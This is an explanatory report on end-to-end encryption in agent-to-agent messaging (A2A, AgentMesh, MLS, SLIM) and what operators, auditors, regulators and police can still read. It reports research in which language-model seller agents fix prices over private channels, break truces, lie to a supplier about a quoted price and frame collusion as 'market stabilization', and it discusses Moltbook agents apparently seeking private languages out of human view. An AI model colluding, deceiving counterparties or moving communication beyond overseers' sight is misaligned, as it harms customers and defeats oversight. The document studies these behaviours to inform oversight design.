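# Encrypted messages between AI agents and the demand for oversight access

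## Who can read a message between two AI agents

An AI agent is software built on a language model that sends messages and takes actions for a person or organisation, called its principal. Its operator is the organisation that runs it and controls its software and settings. One company can be both, but if a small firm rents its agent from a vendor, the vendor is the operator.

*End-to-End Encryption and Purpose-Bound Governance for Agent-to-Agent Messaging* (Chapman, 2026) describes a move from agents coordinated by one organisation to agents with independent principals. A customer's agent may deal with a company's agent, one firm's with another's, or a citizen's with a government office's. Consumers have also started using agents this way. *Agent to Agent communication is coming. How will it work?* (Hylak, 2026) reproduces a post whose writer had told a personal agent to ask his sister's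 agent for her Netflix code.

Messages between AI agents can contain information that both sides want to keep from outsiders, and encryption can protect it. Encryption can also block people who have a reason to read the messages, such as an auditor or the police. How much it hinders them depends on the kind of encryption and on where along the message's path each of them can request a copy.

### The path of a message

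Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open protocol that agents use to find each other and exchange tasks and messages. Google released it in April 2025 and later gave it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. The first stable version came out in March 2026. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), more than 150 organisations back the protocol, and companies run it in production in supply chains, financial services and mobile phones. The foundation now hosts A2A and has an interest in its success. Its announcement names companies for phones and cloud platforms but none for supply chains, so it's hard to tell how much purchasing already happens through A2A.

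IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* illustrates the protocol with a retailer whose order agent places orders with outside suppliers' agents. A slightly more detailed example shows more about who can read what. Suppose a manufacturer needs 10,000 machined brackets, and its buying agent negotiates with a supplier's selling agent.

The supplier starts by publishing an Agent Card, a file that lists what the selling agent can do, where to reach it and how callers must prove who they are. The card sits at a fixed path on the supplier's web domain and is deliberately public. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, points out that no new client can discover an agent whose card needs a password. The buying agent fetches the card and sends a message to an address listed on it. An A2A message consists of parts, which can be text, raw bytes, a link or structured data. Here one part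 gives the quantity and a price ceiling of €14 per bracket, and another carries a confidential drawing.

The selling agent's server responds by opening a task, which is a record with its own identifier, a current state and a history of messages. If a tolerance on the drawing is unclear, the server sets the state to "input required" and sends a question, and the buying agent replies under the same identifier. The task ends when it reaches a final state such as "completed", with a quotation attached. Until then, the buying agent can follow progress by checking with the server repeatedly, holding a connection open to receive updates as they happen, or registering a web address where the server posts them.

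If the drawing is sent as a link, the message contains only an address, and whoever hosts the file can open it even if the agents encrypt their messages, unless the manufacturer also encrypted the file. A2A also treats each agent as opaque. The buying agent gets the selling agent's card, messages and task states, but not its memory, tools or plan, so someone who reads every message between the two still won't see why either agent made an offer.

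In the simplest A2A set-up, the client connects directly to the server. The manufacturer and the supplier instead use a hosted relay, a server that passes messages between agents and may store them for agents that are offline. EMQX, a maker of messaging software, has specified one such arrangement, in which A2A messages go through a broker.

### Transport encryption and end-to-end encryption

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires encrypted connections in production, over HTTPS or, where the agents use a different binding, over TLS. TLS (Transport Layer Security) is the protocol behind the padlock in a web browser, and HTTPS is ordinary web traffic sent through it. TLS turns a readable message (the plaintext) into an unreadable one (the ciphertext) for one network hop. This is called transport encryption, and it does not protect the message between hops.

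When a relay sits between two agents, the buying agent shares one key with the relay, and the relay shares a different key with the selling agent. The buying agent encrypts its message with the first key. The relay decrypts the message, works out where to send it, and encrypts it again with the second key. Someone tapping either cable sees only ciphertext, but the relay can read the price ceiling and the drawing. This breaks no rule, because each connection was encrypted as the specification requires.

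Like relays, other intermediaries can read the full content of a message. Chapman lists any gateway, broker or hosting provider where a TLS connection ends, and the platform that operates either agent. A company may not think of some of these as parties to the conversation. Dangol (2026), in *From Privacy to Workflow Integrity*, looked up who hosts 1,424 publicly registered endpoints of the Model Context Protocol, a related standard that connects agents to tools. Cloudflare was in front of 42% of them, and Cloudflare, Amazon and Google together were in front of 75%. These are tool servers rather than A2A agents, and Dangol calls the registry a snapshot of a fast-moving and partly experimental ecosystem. Still, if hosting for A2A agents is similarly concentrated, a few companies can read a large share of the traffic, provided they end the TLS connections themselves.

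End-to-end encryption prevents the relay from reading messages between hops. *The Messaging Layer Security (MLS) Protocol* (Barnes, Beurdouche and colleagues, 2022) describes the aim of end-to-end encryption as making messages accessible only to the communicating endpoints and not to the servers that deliver them. An endpoint is a place where a message exists in readable form, before encryption or after decryption. The two agents first agree on a key *k* that the relay never learns (MLS, now an internet standard, is one way to do this). The buying agent then encrypts the message *m* twice and sends *E*(*k*₁, *E*(*k*, *m*)). The relay removes the outer layer as before, leaving *E*(*k*, *m*), which it can forward and store but cannot read.

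A relay that cannot read a message's content can still read its metadata, the other facts about the message. Dangol lists the metadata an observer gets for each message: source, destination, time, length and direction. The observer gets these even if the content is perfectly encrypted, since no relay can deliver a message without knowing where it goes. In Chapman's design, the ciphertext travels as one part of an otherwise normal A2A message, so the relay should also be able to read the fields around it, such as the identifier that ties the message to its task. It should also be able to read the caller's login credentials, which, according to the A2A Project, normally travel in the web request's headers, separate from the message.

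A2A has no built-in end-to-end encryption. Chapman's document proposes it as an optional extension, but the document is one person's draft and not yet a standard. The software that implements the draft runs in what Chapman calls a small public network. For now, every intermediary that handles a typical A2A message can probably read it.

Here is what each party can read of the bracket negotiation.

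| Party | With transport encryption only | With end-to-end encryption |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer, operator of the buying agent | Everything its agent sends and receives | The same |
| The supplier, operator of the selling agent | Everything its agent sends and receives | The same |
| The relay | All content and metadata | Metadata only |
| The companies hosting the two models | Whatever text each operator submits to its model, including the other side's messages | The same |
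| An outside auditor | What the client hands over, plus the relay's copy if the relay cooperates | What the client hands over, plus the relay's metadata |
| A regulator | Content from either operator, a model host or the relay | Content from an operator or a model host; metadata from the relay |
| The police | Content from any of these, including the relay | Content from an operator or a model host; metadata from the relay |

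The model hosts keep their access because a language model works on plaintext, so somebody has to decrypt the supplier's offer before the manufacturer's model can process it. A firm can avoid giving a host access by running the model on its own machines. The supplier also keeps its access, and encryption can't stop it from showing the drawing to a third party. Chapman's draft attaches a signed purpose and an expiry date to each message, but concedes that a recipient who has decrypted the message can ignore both, so the signature only makes the breach traceable.

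End-to-end encryption directly changes only the relay's row. The auditor, the regulator and the police are not on the path, so they see only what somebody on the path gives them. With encryption, they lose the relay as a source of readable messages. The relay was convenient because it had both sides' messages in one format, had no stake in the bargain, and could hand over copies without either firm finding out.

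### Four demands for access

"Oversight access" can mean at least four different things here, and an argument for one of them is often a poor argument for another.

**An operator reading its own agent's messages.** The manufacturer wants to see all of the traffic live, including content, because a log read next week would be too late to stop the buying agent from attaching the wrong drawing. In principle, end-to-end encryption doesn't prevent this, because the operator controls the endpoint and can read a message before the agent encrypts it. But some firms check messages at a gateway instead. One example of a gateway is agentgateway, a project hosted by the Agentic AI Foundation, which sits between agents and the surrounding infrastructure and handles routing, policy and observability. If the agent encrypts its messages before they reach such a gateway, the gateway receives only ciphertext,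 and the operator has to move its checks to the endpoint. A firm that rents its agent has less access, since it is the principal but not the operator and can see only what the vendor's contract allows.

**An auditor working for one side.** Suppose the manufacturer hires an auditor to find out whether its buying agent stayed within its instructions. The auditor can usually review a sample of negotiations after they end, but needs to read the messages and have some assurance that the manufacturer hasn't edited or removed any. With transport encryption, the relay's copy could provide that assurance. With end-to-end encryption, the relay's metadata can still show whether messages are missing. If the relay forwarded 212 messages and the manufacturer produced 209, three are missing. Signatures make edits detectable. Chapman's signed messages stay verifiable after the session ends and without any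 intermediary's log, so the manufacturer can't alter the supplier's offer unnoticed. A signature can't reveal that a whole message is absent, so the auditor would also want the relay's count.

Sparse logs may be a bigger problem for an auditor than encryption. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* recommends audit trails for sensitive operations, but it also tells developers to log as little sensitive or personal information as possible, and none unless it is required and properly protected. An operator who follows this advice could end up with a log that shows the agent accepted a quotation on Tuesday but omits the price.

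**A regulator supervising a sector** looks for patterns across many firms. A competition authority that suspects several suppliers' selling agents of moving towards the same price would learn almost nothing from the bracket negotiation alone. It needs a broad sample of messages from many suppliers over months, and it must be able to read at least the quotations. Most of the sample can be collected after the fact, though a supervisor of fast-moving markets might need some of it live. A big relay would be the obvious place to draw this sample, but if the relay holds only ciphertext, the regulator has to go to the firms one at a time.

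The regulator could partly manage with metadata. Dangol trained a classifier on the metadata of real A2A traffic between agents, and it identified the type of task about six times as often as chance, even from just the opening of an exchange. It lost this ability on workflows whose shape was not in its training data. So a regulator with metadata could probably map who deals with whom and recognise familiar kinds of business. It would not see prices, and it would be weakest on new kinds of arrangement, which may be the ones it most needs to find.

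**Police investigating a crime** want far fewer messages than a regulator does, but more from each. They have a named target, want both content and metadata, and often want stored and future messages without the target's knowledge. This secrecy distinguishes their demand from the manufacturer's own monitoring and from an audit it has invited. If the manufacturer is the suspect, asking it for its buying agent's messages would reveal the investigation. The relay could supply them secretly under transport encryption, but under end-to-end encryption it can supply only a list of contacts and times. Police must then get the content from the supplier, from a model host that has kept the text, or through covert access to one of the endpoints. National law determines which of these they may compel.

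Even without encryption, old messages can be read only if somebody stored them. The A2A software kits can keep tasks in a database, which Ghumare recommends for anything a customer touches, but the default is to keep them in memory. A supplier that never changed the default loses its server's record of the negotiation when the server restarts.

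## What confidentiality protects and what reading the messages reveals

When a server stores agents' messages, their privacy depends on how well its owner has secured it. Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026 and within days had left its agents' private messages open to anyone. It also became famous for posts in which agents seemed to want ways of talking that humans couldn't follow. Moltbook therefore provides evidence both for keeping agents' messages confidential and for reading them.

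### The exposed messages on Moltbook

Moltbook kept its data in Supabase, a hosted database service. Researchers at the security company Wiz browsed the site as ordinary visitors and within minutes found a database key in the code the site sends to every browser. As Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains, publishing this kind of key is normally safe because separate rules limit which rows a visitor can read. Moltbook had never set up those rules, so anyone with the key could access the entire production database without logging in.

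Wiz reported about 4.75 million exposed records, including login tokens for 1.5 million agents, some 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. Fortune (2026) reported thousands of private messages, but Wiz counted conversations, so the number of messages may be much higher. Moltbook stored the conversations without encryption or access controls, and some contained credentials for other companies' services, including OpenAI API keys. Anyone who read them could have used those keys to run OpenAI's models at the owners' expense.

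Wiz first contacted Moltbook at 21:48 UTC on 31 January. The site closed the table of private messages about two and a half hours later, and the last exposed tables by 01:00. Another security researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had found the same flaw independently, so at least two outsiders had access before the fix. Wiz deleted the data it had collected. Its report includes no analysis of access logs, so someone less scrupulous may also have gained access.

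If the agents had encrypted their private messages end to end, the API keys in them would have been safe despite the missing rules. A stranger could still have used the login tokens to write under any agent's name, unless the recipient checked a signature made with a key that Moltbook didn't hold.

Competent access control would have prevented the problem at Moltbook without cryptography, since the problem came down to one setting. But an agent's owner has no way to inspect a platform's database settings. Moltbook's founder had said publicly that AI wrote all of the site's code, and owners still let their agents send API keys through it. End-to-end encryption would have protected the owners without requiring them to trust the founder's work.

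The exposure is also a problem for overseers who want to rely on a platform's copy of the messages. The key allowed writing as well as reading, and Wiz tested this by changing the text of a live post. An auditor who took records from Moltbook's database during those days could not have been sure they were genuine.

Moltbook was a hurried consumer project, and a relay that a company pays for would probably be better run, so the case is weak evidence of how often such exposures happen. It is better evidence of what agents put in private messages when their owners assume nobody else can read them.

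### Sellers with a private message channel

The case for reading messages is strongest where they reveal wrongdoing that an overseer couldn't establish otherwise. Price-fixing is a good test, because competition law generally forbids competitors to agree on prices but lets each of them set a high price independently. An overseer who sees only prices has to guess whether there was an agreement.

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) describes simulated markets where five sellers and five buyers, all language models, traded metal in lots over 30 rounds. Each lot cost the seller $80 and was worth $100 to the buyer, so the experimenters took $90 as the competitive price. In every round, each agent could post one price. The market then matched the highest bids with the lowest asks and set the trade price halfway between them, so a bid of $94 and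 an ask of $92 produced a trade at $93.

The prompts told sellers to maximise profit and did not suggest collusion. Each seller could send one message per round to all the others in ten sessions, while in another ten the sellers could not message each other. The agents in this comparison ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025.

Agrawal and colleagues also tried two changes to the sessions with messages. In one, an "overseer" model read all of the sellers' messages, and the prompt warned sellers that they would lose their trading licences if the overseer caught them colluding. In the other, the prompt included a note from the seller's chief executive threatening to decommission the agent if its margins were too thin. The last column of the table is only a rough estimate of how many lots the sellers sold, because it divides their total profit by their average margin over the $80 cost.

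| Condition | Average trade price (95% interval) | Sellers' total profit | Implied trades, out of 150 possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 (86.18 to 89.69) | $613 | about 79 |
| Messages | $90.52 (88.06 to 92.87) | $451 | about 43 |
| Messages and overseer | $86.24 (85.15 to 87.30) | $365 | about 58 |
| Messages and pressure | $96.26 (95.84 to 96.60) | $378 | about 23 |
| Messages, overseer and pressure | $96.16 (95.65 to 96.55) | $450 | about 28 |

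Someone who could not read the messages could have concluded little from the first two rows. The average price with messages was 52 cents above the competitive level, but its interval overlaps with the one for sessions without messages. A real overseer would be worse off, with one market to look at, no control group, and only a vague idea of the sellers' costs.

The asking prices and the volume of trade are more informative. When sellers had a message channel, their asking prices stayed above $90 on average and converged as the session went on. Without a channel, asking prices no longer exceeded the competitive level after the first ten rounds. Sellers with a channel also seem to have sold only about half as many lots. A competition authority that saw high, converging asking prices and falling sales would have good reason to open an inquiry.

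It still couldn't show an agreement, because every seller could see the others' asks and match them without sending a message. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) cites 2024 experiments by Fish and colleagues in which language-model pricing agents reached collusive outcomes with no communication channel. Agrawal and colleagues put the prices in those experiments at 30–40% above competitive levels. A suspicious price pattern may therefore be even weaker evidence of an agreement among software sellers than among human ones.

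The messages are much less ambiguous. One seller, asking $97.56 in the first round, wrote to the others, "Let's hold firm on higher asks for now". Another, under pressure from its chief executive, urged the group to stay above $96.57. Nobody had sold anything by the tenth round of that session, so the trade record was empty, but the messages contained a specific price floor.

Some of the evidence for collusion in these experiments comes from the sellers' private reasoning rather than from prices or messages. To measure how far sellers tried to coordinate, Agrawal and colleagues had a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, rate each seller's reasoning from 1 to 4, deliberately excluding the messages. The scores were clearly higher when sellers had a channel. But in a real deployment, this reasoning would never pass through a relay. The messages printed in the paper are only examples, so we can't tell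 from them how often message text alone would have been enough to prove an agreement.

Having their messages read also seems to have changed what sellers did. With the overseer present, the average trade price fell to $86.24, and the interval doesn't overlap with the one for unmonitored sessions with messages. It's unclear how much of the drop came from the reading, because the experiment combined it with the warning and a penalty. The penalty applied once the overseer gave its top score for collusion, and it limited all sellers' messages to five characters for the rest of the session. The effect vanished under pressure for profit, where prices were about $96 with or without the overseer.

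Anto and Vazquez, in *Oversight is Not Compliance*, found similarly uneven results when they intervened in the decisions of two competing pricing agents. Vetoes brought Claude Sonnet 4 to the competitive price, but GPT-5.4 mini stayed above it under all three interventions. An overseer that reads everything may therefore gain more evidence without lowering prices.

Reading the messages may also not reveal what the agents mean by them. For example, one monitored seller privately planned to sound out the others without signalling collusion, then sent a message wishing them luck and asking about demand.

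### Price-fixing emails in simulated vending businesses

GPT-4.1 is now an old model. More recent evidence comes from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models by having them run simulated and real businesses. Its *Vending-Bench 2* puts a model in charge of a simulated vending machine business for a year and scores it on its final bank balance. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email one another.

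Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, used those emails to fix prices. Inc. quotes a message to a rival in which it proposed $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, and Futurism reports that the price of water rose to $3. The email rules out innocent explanations for that increase. Someone who watched only the machines could have attributed it to a cartel, but equally to a more expensive supplier, a hot week or one machine copying another.

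Andon Labs has repeated the test on later models, with very different results:

- **Claude Opus 4.8, May 2026.** It still joined cartels, though less than earlier models had, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026).
- **Claude Fable 5, June 2026.** Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Fable 5 started every cartel, Opus 4.8 accepted invitations, and GPT-5.5 never did.
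- **Claude Opus 5.** It proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games.
- **Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026.** It considered and rejected collusion about thirty times and never took part, as Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports. The two rivals in the title didn't collude either.

These are small samples. In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to forming cartels, a gap that large would turn up by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents. That explains only part of the difference, because the share of emails in which it tried to coordinate was more than double Opus 4.8's. The results suggest that collusion isn't a fixed trait of language-model sellers, so an overseer can't assume that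 this year's agents collude as much or as little as last year's.

The emails reveal at least two facts that prices would not. The first is who proposed an agreement. When Fable 5 proposes a price and Opus 4.8 accepts, both machines charge the same price, and only the emails show which model suggested it. The second is that an agreement existed and was broken. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi, a Chinese model. If two machines agree on a price and one soon undercuts the other, the price record may look like ordinary competition, even though both took part in price-fixing.

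Emails to suppliers revealed another kind of misconduct. Opus 5.5 told a competing supplier that its current supplier charged $1.00 for a can of soda. It was actually paying $1.35, and the current supplier had refused its request for the $1.00 price. The new supplier matched the false quote. In the accounts, it would look as though the agent had found a cheaper supplier.

Reading the email would not have exposed the lie either, since a claim to pay $1.00 is plausible. An overseer also needs the invoices. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it when writing, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. In the bracket negotiation, an auditor working for the manufacturer could check this for the buying agent, but the relay could not, even if it read every word of the messages.

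The same is true of much of the striking evidence in these reports. Andon Labs runs the simulation, so it sees the models' reasoning and notes as well as their emails. In its reasoning, Fable 5 at one point ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered proposing a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". Someone who read only Opus 5.5's emails would miss most of its thirty or so refusals, because an agent that privately decides against a cartel may send no email about it. This evidence therefore supports giving operators access to their own agents more than giving relays or governments access to messages in transit.

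The evidence also comes from a game, in which Fable 5 reasoned at one point that it could skip a payment to customers because they were "part of the simulation anyway". A model that thinks nobody can get hurt may collude more readily than it would with real customers, so the cartel rates are a poor guide to how common price-fixing is among deployed agents. The simulations are still useful for comparing kinds of evidence, since a price-fixing email is as readable in a real market as in a simulated one.

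### Who wrote the calls for private channels

In Moltbook's first days, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, marvelled that its agents were discussing "even how to speak privately", and screenshots of agents apparently inventing a private language spread on social media. It's doubtful how much of this the agents came up with themselves. If they were organising of their own accord to escape human readers, overseers would have an obvious reason to insist on access before they succeeded.

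Wiz found that a person could post as an "agent" with a simple web request, and that Moltbook had no way to check whether the poster was an AI. About 17,000 people owned the site's 1.5 million registered agents, an average of about 88 each. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, looked into several of the most popular screenshots. Some led to human marketing accounts, and others showed posts that did not exist on the site. The Network Contagion Research Institute, which studies online manipulation, examined about 47,000 posts and called it "fundamentally ambiguous" whether humans or AI had written them.

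Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to resolve the ambiguity with timestamps. The software behind most Moltbook agents wakes them on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, so an agent left to itself should post at fairly even intervals. A person who tells it to post immediately makes those intervals less even. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their mean. Li classified accounts with a ratio below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were classified as autonomous, 54.8% were classified as human-influenced, and 29.9% fell in between.

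Li then searched for the first appearance of six themes that had made headlines, including secret languages. None of the six started with a clearly autonomous account. This finding is weaker for secret languages because Li couldn't classify the first account to raise the topic. After a 44-hour shutdown forced agents to log in again, the topic fell only from 0.75% of posts to 0.48%, while hostility to humans fell sevenfold. Li rated the origin of the secret-language posts as mixed. Some agents probably did pick up the subject without a person prompting each post.

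The 15.3% figure also needs some caution. Li's main check on the method is what happened after the shutdown, but Li explains this in two contradictory ways. In the first six hours, 87.7% of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, which Li attributes to people logging back in before their unattended agents could return. But regular posters made up 47.9% of accounts over the first few days after the restart, which Li attributes to scheduled agents needing no manual help to resume.

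Regular timing doesn't make an agent independent of people, either. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that Moltbook agents follow configuration files in which a person sets the agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. An owner could write "argue for private channels" into such a file once, and the agent would then do so every four hours and count as autonomous on Li's measure.

An overseer needs to know whether an owner staged these posts or an agent produced them unprompted, because that determines whether to question the owner or the agent's operator. The text helped little with this. Li also scored posts for promotional language and similar signs of human involvement, and the scores had no significant relation to the timing. Four accounts on Moltbook produced 32.4% of all comments, and Li traced them to what looks like a single operation because they tended to comment on the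 same post within seconds of each other. Their comments were more varied than those of typical accounts, so someone who had only the text might well have taken them for four unconnected agents. The timestamps that linked the accounts are metadata, which encryption would have left readable.

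## How end-to-end encryption works in agent protocols

End-to-end encryption needs a key that both agents have and the relay doesn't. Agreeing on that key is the hard part, because the agents may never have dealt with each other, and everything they send to set it up passes through the relay. Messaging apps solved this problem years ago, and agent protocols mostly reuse their solutions. Microsoft's AgentMesh borrows from the Signal app and connects agents in pairs. SLIM, a transport layer for A2A, and Chapman's draft use MLS, which also handles groups.

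### A session in AgentMesh

Microsoft's *AgentMesh Wire Protocol* (April 2026) is a draft from the company's Agent Governance Toolkit, software that checks and logs what agents do. Microsoft preferred Signal's protocol to MLS because it already had a working Python version and because agents mostly talk in pairs. Parts of the draft are unfinished, such as the worked values for testing implementations, which are still placeholders. But it describes every step of a session, so suppose both firms use it for the bracket negotiation.

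The supplier's selling agent may be offline when a buyer wants to reach it, so it leaves a bundle of public keys at a registry and keeps the matching private keys. The bundle contains a long-lived identity key, a signed pre-key that the agent should replace every seven days, and a stock of one-time pre-keys, each good for a single session. The signature on the signed pre-key shows that it comes from the owner of the identity key.

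An agent's name on the network is a shortened hash of its public signing key, so anyone who has the key can recompute the name and check that it matches. Even so, Microsoft warns that a compromised registry could substitute its own keys, place itself between the two agents and read everything they send. The buying agent could catch this if it had learned the supplier's name from a source other than the registry and checked the key against it. Microsoft's list of steps for the agent that opens a session doesn't include this check.

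Next, the buying agent sends a KNOCK, a signed request that gives the action it wants, a short description and the permissions the task requires. In Microsoft's example, an agent asks to process a refund. The selling agent runs its policy checks and sends a signed acceptance or refusal. An acceptance can set conditions, such as a limit of 100 messages within an hour.

The relay can read the KNOCK because the agents don't share a key yet, although Microsoft describes the relay as seeing only names, message identifiers, times and ciphertext. In the bracket negotiation, the relay might read "request quotation for 10,000 machined brackets", but not the price or the drawing, which come later. An overseer with access to the relay would therefore get a signed statement of purpose for every session. That statement may not be true, since an agent could send a KNOCK about brackets and then discuss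 price floors with a rival without the relay detecting it.

If the selling agent accepts, the buying agent fetches the supplier's bundle and runs X3DH (Extended Triple Diffie-Hellman), a method Signal published. In a Diffie-Hellman exchange, each side computes a public key from a private number, *A* from *a* and *B* from *b*. Combining *a* with *B* gives the same result as combining *b* with *A*, but someone who has seen only *A* and *B* can't feasibly compute that result. AgentMesh does the arithmetic on an elliptic curve called Curve25519, and this version of the exchange is called X25519.

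X3DH repeats the exchange with different pairs of keys. The buying agent generates a fresh ephemeral key for the session and computes four values:

| Term | Buyer's key | Seller's key | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DH1 | Identity key | Signed pre-key | Ties the session to the buyer's identity |
| DH2 | Ephemeral key | Identity key | Ties the session to the seller's identity |
| DH3 | Ephemeral key | Signed pre-key | A thief who later steals both identity keys still can't recover the session key |
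| DH4 | Ephemeral key | One-time pre-key | A thief who later steals every remaining key can't recover it either, because the seller deletes this one after use |

The buying agent joins the four values and derives a 32-byte session key from them, *SK* = HKDF(DH1 ‖ DH2 ‖ DH3 ‖ DH4), where HKDF is a standard key derivation function. Along with its first encrypted message, it sends its identity public key, its ephemeral public key and the number of the one-time key it used. The selling agent can then compute the same four values using its own private keys. If the registry has run out of the supplier's one-time keys, both agents skip DH4.

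The session key starts the Double Ratchet, Signal's method for changing keys as a conversation goes on. Each side keeps a chain key, and for every message it computes two new values:

*message key* = HMAC(*chain key*, 1)

*next chain key* = HMAC(*chain key*, 2)

The agent then deletes the old keys. HMAC is a one-way function, so someone who steals the current chain key can compute the later keys in that chain but none of the earlier ones.

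That alone wouldn't lock out a thief who had already copied an agent's keys. So each time the turn passes between agents, the one replying generates a new Diffie-Hellman key pair, puts the public half in the message header, and mixes the new shared result into the keys. Suppose a thief copies the selling agent's entire state on Monday night and keeps recording the traffic. The thief can read the buying agent's next turn. But when that turn arrives, the selling agent generates a key pair the thief doesn't have, so the thief can't read its reply or anything after it.

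The relay receives each message as ciphertext. If the selling agent is offline, the relay stores the ciphertext for up to 72 hours by default and deletes it once the agent confirms receipt. The relay can read the message header, which gives the message's position in the sender's current turn and the length of the sender's previous turn. It can't change these numbers without the recipient noticing, and an auditor could use them to spot gaps in a log.

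AgentMesh agents sign KNOCKs but not the messages that follow. Both agents hold the same message key, so either could have produced any given ciphertext. The selling agent knows that an offer came from the buyer because it didn't write the offer itself, but it can't prove this to an auditor. This may suit two friends chatting, but it's less welcome to a firm that wants to hold a supplier to a quotation.

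### MLS groups and SLIM

Pairwise sessions become unwieldy in groups, because *N* agents need *N*(*N* − 1)/2 of them. Five agents need 10 sessions and fifty need 1,225. Microsoft has left group messaging for a second version of AgentMesh, which will use MLS.

In MLS, all members of a group share one secret for a period called an epoch. The protocol places the members at the leaves of a binary tree in which every node can have its own key pair. Each member knows only the private keys on the path from its own leaf to the root. To refresh its keys, a member replaces the ones on its path and encrypts the new secrets once per level of the tree. In a well-filled tree of 1,000 members, that takes about ten encryptions, compared with 999 for pairwise sessions.

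To add an agent, an existing member fetches one of the newcomer's single-use key bundles and sends the newcomer a Welcome message. It sends everyone else a Commit, which announces the change and starts a new epoch. The newcomer can't read messages from before it joined, and a member removed by a Commit can't read messages sent afterward. All members can therefore see from the membership list who can decrypt the group's messages, including any auditor they let in.

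Chapman describes a software failure in which a Commit reaches only some members of the group, leaving the rest in the old epoch and unable to decrypt new messages. His draft's only remedy is to drop the session and start again. The draft also allows a single member, such as the host of a room, to make all changes to the group, so whoever runs that member decides who can read the conversation.

SLIM (Secure Low-Latency Interactive Messaging) comes from AGNTCY, an open-source project that builds infrastructure for agents. It replaces the direct web connections that A2A normally uses. Agents register with a network of routing nodes, so an agent behind a company firewall can receive messages without a server open to the internet. A software library at each agent handles the encryption. The routing nodes don't run the encryption code, so they can't read the messages they forward.

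SLIM supports both pair and group sessions, but A2A currently runs over it only in pairs. The developer also chooses whether to turn on MLS for each session, so an overseer or a customer can't tell whether two firms' messages are end-to-end encrypted just from knowing that they use SLIM. The nodes also need an address to forward messages to, which in SLIM is a name made up of an organisation, a namespace, a service and an instance. One of AGNTCY's examples contains the service name "search-agent", so the address alone reveals what the recipient does.

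### Signed messages in Chapman's draft

Chapman puts a signed envelope, which he calls a Governed Object, inside the MLS encryption. It holds the payload, a unique identifier, the signer's identity, the time of issue, a purpose, and usually an expiry date, all covered by the signature. The envelope provides the proof that AgentMesh's messages lack. Because the identity contains the signer's public key, an auditor can verify the message offline years later, even if the company that issued it no longer exists.

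A valid signature shows who wrote a message but not who sent it. In a group of three suppliers, one could resend another's old signed offer. Chapman therefore requires the recipient to run six checks in order before it acts on a message: the format, the signature, whether the signer is the group member that sent the message, the expiry date, whether the message has arrived before, and whether the recipient's own settings allow the stated purpose. He notes that developers easily forget to check that the signer and sender match.

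The last check runs on the recipient's own computer, so the cryptography doesn't enforce the purpose. Chapman leaves stronger methods out of scope, such as keys that work only for one purpose.

His rules also make auditing harder. Recipients must not keep a payload past its expiry date unless a separate legal obligation requires it. The supplier's quotation would stay verifiable indefinitely, but a manufacturer that follows the rules may have deleted it before an auditor asks for it. A firm that wants usable evidence would need long expiry dates or a legal duty to keep records. The signature also identifies only a key, and linking that key to a company takes a further credential, which the draft doesn't cover.

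No working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that publishes internet standards, has adopted the draft. The August version expires on 2 February 2027 unless Chapman renews or replaces it. Chapman's first test cases showed that a sender could extend a short-lived message indefinitely by adding a second, later expiry date, because his software ignored the earlier one. The current draft requires recipients to apply the earlier date.

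### Why old ciphertext stays closed

Suppose the relay keeps a copy of Monday's ciphertext, and on Friday the police obtain an order for the supplier's keys. The supplier hands over every key its agent holds, but none of them can decrypt Monday's messages. The agent deleted those messages' keys after using them, and nobody can reverse HMAC to recover them from the keys that remain. This property is called forward secrecy, and both Signal's protocol and MLS provide it.

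An overseer therefore can't collect everyone's ciphertext and ask for the keys later, when it suspects something. It has to find someone who kept the plaintext, or arrange access before the conversation starts. This matters most to police and regulators, who often learn only afterwards which conversations were important. A manufacturer monitoring its own agent is unaffected, since it can save each message as the agent reads it.

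Forward secrecy depends on the agents really deleting their keys, and AgentMesh leaves a few gaps:

- **Late messages.** If messages arrive out of order, the agent saves the keys of the missing ones, up to 100 per session. Microsoft recommends writing these keys to disk. It also states that a thief who steals the current state can read only future messages, but the saved keys would open some past ones too.
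- **Sessions without a one-time key.** When the one-time keys have run out, the seller's identity key and signed pre-key are enough to recover the session key and read the buyer's first turn. The registry keeps an old signed pre-key for 14 days after its replacement, so the seller probably has to keep the private half for about three weeks. Each fetch of a bundle uses up a one-time key, and Microsoft mentions a limit on how fast agents upload keys but none on how fast others fetch them.
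- **Backups.** The agent can save its session state, including private keys, as a text file. A nightly backup of that file preserves keys that the agent itself later deletes. For agents that exchange messages every few seconds, one backup would expose only a turn or two. For a session that sat idle overnight, it could expose most of the next morning's first exchange.

These gaps might help in a particular investigation, but they're too narrow and accidental for anyone to build routine oversight on.

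### The model host and the end of the protected path

AgentMesh's encryption ends inside the agent's own software, so a company that hosts the agent's model still reads whatever the software sends it.

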